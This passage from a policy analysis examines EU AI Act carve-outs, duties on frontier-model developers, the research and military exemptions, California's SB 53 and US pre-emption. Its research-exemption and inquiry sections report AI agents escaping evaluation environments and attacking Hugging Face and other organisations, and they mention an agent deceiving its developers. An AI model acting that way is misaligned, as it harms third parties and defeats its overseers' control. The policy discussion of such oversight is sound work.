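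Nobody can yet compare results, because the Colorado and California rules haven't started and South Korea's are in their first year, when no fines apply. Colorado's attorney general must report every January from 2028 how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. But those figures will leave out most decisions that hospitals and insurers make about patients and policyholders, so they won't show whether the exempted industries treat people any worse.

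## What do carve-outs imply for frontier models?

The EU's sectoral carve-outs leave intact the AI Act's duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties apply to the model, and Article 2(2) removes only duties on high-risk systems. A developer therefore has the same duties whether its model is used in a car, a scanner or a chatbot. A carve-out can remove the duties on the finished product and, less visibly, the provisions that require the developer and the product maker to share information. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, gain more from the exemptions for research, military use, and companies already covered by another government's rules.

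### Duties that stay with the model

Chapter V of the Act has two tiers. The first, Article 53, requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that "placing on the market" covers the first supply in the EU by any means, paid or free, including access over the internet.

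Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. They must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission gets access to models, chooses outside experts and runs cases that may end in a fine.

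The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these short articles into procedures. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a written safety framework, evaluations before release and deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the Code went further than the Act. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

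A developer may use the Code to demonstrate that it meets Articles 53 and 55, but signing it is not deemed compliance. The European Union stated in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity by implementing act. There are no European standards for general-purpose models yet, so the Code is still the most detailed account of what the Commission expects.

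Model duties can't replace product duties, because the two deal with harms of different sizes. Model duties address systemic risks, which could spread through the EU on a large scale. A model that often fails to notice people who crouch could pass every test in the Code and still be unfit to steer a forklift.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer sells access to the same model to three unrelated companies, and each uses it in a high-risk system. One system plans a forklift's route around people, another drafts diagnoses from medical scans, and the third reads applicants' statements for a bank and recommends refusals.

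| | Forklift | Diagnostic software | Bank tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Product maker | What the Commission writes into machinery law by August 2028 | Articles 8 to 15 and related duties from August 2028, unless the device bill removes them | Articles 8 to 15 and related duties from December 2027, with the concessions for finance |
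| Written agreement between the two (Article 25(4)) | Not required | Required | Required |
| Who investigates the product | Machinery authority | Device authority | Financial supervisor |
| Can that authority get information about the model through the AI Office (Article 75(3))? | Not under the AI Act | Yes | Yes |
| Who investigates the model | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as two regulatory objects, the model under Chapter V and the system under Chapter III. The carve-out removes most of the Chapter III duties and also the provisions that connect the two sets of duties.

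One of those connections is Article 25(4), which requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment strengthened it by adding an explicit mention of AI model suppliers and making breaches punishable by a fine. This doesn't help the forklift manufacturer, because Article 2(2) does not preserve Article 25 for machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to reflect it in the Machinery Regulation.

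The loss would matter if the developer replaced the model with a newer version that was better on average but worse at judging distance in a dim hall. A hospital software company would have a legal basis for demanding notice and access for testing. The forklift manufacturer would depend on its contract, and a small company can seldom change a large developer's standard terms. It could still rely on Article 53, which requires developers to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on their models. But that documentation is meant to explain the model's capabilities and limits and to help those companies meet their obligations "pursuant to this Regulation", and the forklift manufacturer has almost no such obligations.

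Medical device law would partly make up for a similar loss if devices moved to Section B, because it already requires manufacturers to control their suppliers as part of quality management. Even for products that stay in Section A, the Commission could limit Article 25 under Article 2(13) if product law protects people equally well, though few product laws were written for suppliers that change their components overnight.

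Carve-outs can also make it harder for investigators to get information about the model inside a product. A device authority that can't get essential information about the model may ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. A machinery authority would have to rely on ordinary market surveillance powers, which mainly concern manufacturers, importers and distributors. It might find that the forklift miscalculated a distance without learning that the model's developer had seen the same error elsewhere.

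If the same developer built both the model and the finished system, the AI Office would normally supervise both. Article 75(1) makes four exceptions: systems related to Annex I products, systems for critical infrastructure such as power grids, systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions within their own supervisors' remit, and systems used in the administration of justice. A chatbot company that started selling diagnostic software would therefore answer to the AI Office for the model and to a national authority for the device.

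The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, which can include chatbots, than over the models that run them. For systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, seal records, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. For models, it can request documents, run evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not provide for inspections of premises.

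### Does the research exemption cover tests that go wrong?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

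There is a good case for exempting research, because a university group shouldn't need a compliance department to test an idea. But the exemption may protect the wrong people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models with their papers, on platforms such as GitHub, may be liable under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a modest model could therefore have duties that a company claims not to have for a far more dangerous model it hasn't released.

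The question became practical in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack five days later to agents in one of its internal evaluations. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten of its own evaluation runs.

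Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that several lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. Zhang Ying sets out the textual argument in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes. On a literal reading, a model used only inside the laboratory has no provider and triggers no duties.

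Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the EU AI Act. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, and the objections to them. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, a company that had started using a model for its daily work could no longer treat the model as an experiment.

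Article 2(8) probably applies differently to OpenAI's two models. It protects only activities before a model is placed on the market, so OpenAI can hardly rely on it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The Commission's legal position is weaker for the unreleased model. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that this "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

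There are still arguments for applying the Act to a model before its release. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use, and a developer that has released models with systemic risk already has that duty. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That argument is less convincing, because the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, and OpenAI intended to run a simulation.

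The third argument rests on recital 97, which excludes models used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential for a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for next year's commercial model is arguably essential to a product. Recitals can't create duties, though, so a court would give the recital less weight than the articles.

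*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that may be technically lawful under the Act but defeats its purpose. Keeping a model in-house indefinitely could be an example. A company might do so for honest reasons, such as fear that customers would misuse the model, and still avoid duties that would have required it to test and secure the model properly.

### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

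The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang says more than 30 developers received them. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen later said the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

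*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. Constantin adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient before sending its requests. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

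No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which resembles the argument based on the word "development" in Article 55.

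Developers may also not have to report every escape. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Under the Act, a "serious incident" must have a serious result, such as a death, major property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent that escapes and is switched off within the hour may cause none of these. Airlines and aircraft designers, by contrast, must report events that could have endangered an aircraft, and regulators learn a great deal from these near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, which found that neither the AI Act nor California's frontier law requires reports of near misses.

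### Military and national security use

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. One reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Another, given in the preamble, is that international law is a better framework for weapons. France pressed for a broad exemption in the 2023 negotiations, and digital-rights groups opposed it because it also covers private companies that work for security services.

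The exemption mentions systems but not models. If a developer sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry, Chapter V still applies to the model, while the ministry's targeting or intelligence system is outside the Act. The text is less clear about a variant with weaker refusals that the developer trains only for the ministry. The developer could call it part of a military system, and the AI Office could call it a version of a model already on the market. Either way, the Commission would have trouble inspecting it, because the member state would invoke national security.

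The military exclusion has no equivalence test and doesn't require anyone to write replacement rules. Armed forces do their own testing and legal review, some of it strict, but outsiders can't compare it with Articles 8 to 15. One safeguard that would suit both sides is to keep the civilian duties on the underlying model and let the military decide about the system.

### When one frontier law defers to another

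California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Apollo Research contrasts this explicit coverage of internal use with the AI Act, in which internal models are "not obviously" in scope.

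SB 53 has a well-designed deference clause. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule counts as breaking California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The clause covers only incident reporting, so developers must still publish a framework and provide risk summaries.

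Judging whether rules are equivalent will still be difficult. A federal rule might demand reports within three days, but only when somebody has died. Its deadline would be a fifth as long as California's, and it wouldn't cover an agent that deceived its developers without hurting anyone. The office would have to decide whether faster reporting makes up for narrower coverage. It should probably decide that it doesn't, because a quick report of a death doesn't replace a warning that might have prevented it.

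OpenAI had asked for something broader in an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, proposing that the state treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have treated membership as equivalent to compliance, although a company can leave a voluntary agreement and its signature is little evidence of how well it follows the text. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while industry associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

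New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, follows much of California's wording after amendments negotiated by the governor. It gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Because the two states' laws are similar, a developer can publish largely the same framework in both, which achieves part of what a deference clause would. Zhang notes that an Illinois measure goes further by naming development as a trigger.

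Federal pre-emption would remove state rules, along with any carve-outs in them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic and forty state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considered burdensome and to rely on existing sector agencies instead of creating a new regulator. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman fund a political group that supports a single national standard and campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic has funded a group on the other side.

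Supporters of pre-emption have a serious argument that a model trained in Texas and used in every state can't sensibly comply with fifty sets of design rules. That argument supports a single national standard, but pre-emption could also remove state rules without replacing them. If Congress overrode SB 53 and told sector agencies to handle AI, no agency would receive the reports that now go to California's emergency office unless Congress gave one that job.

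### Sector agencies, rules for developers, or both

One argument for relying on sector agencies is that a model hurts people through particular uses. A bank examiner can recognise an unfair loan refusal, and a device assessor can recognise a missed tumour, without examining the model itself. Governments of countries without a frontier developer also have reason to prefer this approach because they can't license or tax the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who concludes that such governments can achieve most by regulating deployment.

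The case for regulating developers begins with the fact that a model gets its dangerous capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, most duties fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms. None of those outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement comes only after harm has happened.

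The sector approach does worst on loss of control. No sector agency supervised the test in which OpenAI's agents escaped. Zhang observes that a human who did the same things would have committed a series of crimes, but criminal law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. A defender of the sector approach could answer that the damage came through ordinary security weaknesses, so regulators should make likely targets harder to break into. That would help with agents of the kind seen in 2026, but it wouldn't help anyone find a hole in a developer's test environment before an agent escapes.

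Cyberattacks are a better test of the two approaches because several regulators already deal with them. In the EU, banks, operators of essential services, and manufacturers of connected products all have security duties under separate laws. Unlike rules on developers, those laws protect against human and AI attackers alike, even if the attacker uses a model from a developer outside the EU's reach. But a bank supervisor learns of a new attack method when someone uses it against a bank, while the developer may have seen its model perform the method months before release. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. The offer was voluntary, and another company could have waited for the AI Office to demand access.

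The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* accepts that leaving malicious use of AI to national and sector law avoids overlaps within the EU, but doubts that other countries have comparable laws. The same doubt applies within the EU to sectors that don't have AI rules yet.

Combining the two approaches is therefore the most defensible choice, and the EU has broadly made it. It also takes the most work, because somebody has to keep the parts connected. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the duties on developers are valuable because they link up, with evaluations feeding the documentation that product makers and regulators use. For machinery, that connection stops at the manufacturer. Critics would add that companies wanted carve-outs because they had too many authorities to deal with, and that a maker of AI products will sometimes face one more under the combination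 than under either approach alone.

### Four conditions for a carve-out

The cases in machinery, medical devices, cars, finance and American state law suggest four conditions that a legislature could attach to any future carve-out, including one for frontier developers.

Machinery law now has a named list of duties, so a court or a trade union can check the Commission's new rules against it item by item. But any duty the drafters forget is lost, as Article 25 was for forklifts, and a list written for today's models may miss later risks. Every list therefore needs a general standard alongside it, like the consistent level of protection required for machinery.

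An exemption should start only after the substitute rules have been shown to be equivalent to the general law. SB 53 requires a designation first, and Article 2(13) of the AI Act requires a delegated act. Colorado's exemption for hospitals and the EU's exemption for military systems require no such step. Companies object that regulators are slow and that they will have to follow two sets of rules while they wait. That burden is real, and a deadline for answering requests would limit it. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because companies could then get exemptions that an overloaded office had never examined.

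Section A products have a fallback if their replacement rules are late, but machinery does not. Pre-empting state frontier laws before federal rules exist would repeat machinery's weaker arrangement on a larger scale. Manufacturers object that a fallback makes them prepare for rules that may apply for only a few months. For AI, most of that preparation (testing, logging and documenting the data) would not be wasted, because any serious replacement would also require it.

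If the same model misjudges distances in a forklift, a lift and a car, three authorities may each hold one puzzling report. The AI Office is the natural body to compare these reports, but nothing in the AI Act requires machinery or vehicle authorities to send them. Requiring this would add little work and leave decisions about matters such as brakes to the authorities with that expertise.

The objections to a central body are mostly about capacity and politics. Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The 2026 amendment promises the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to yearly budget negotiations. A single office is also easier to lobby than twenty, and a mistake there affects every industry at once. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society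 groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests the groups don't take enforcement for granted. Keeping sector authorities free to act on their own evidence would limit the damage if the central office were slow or timid.
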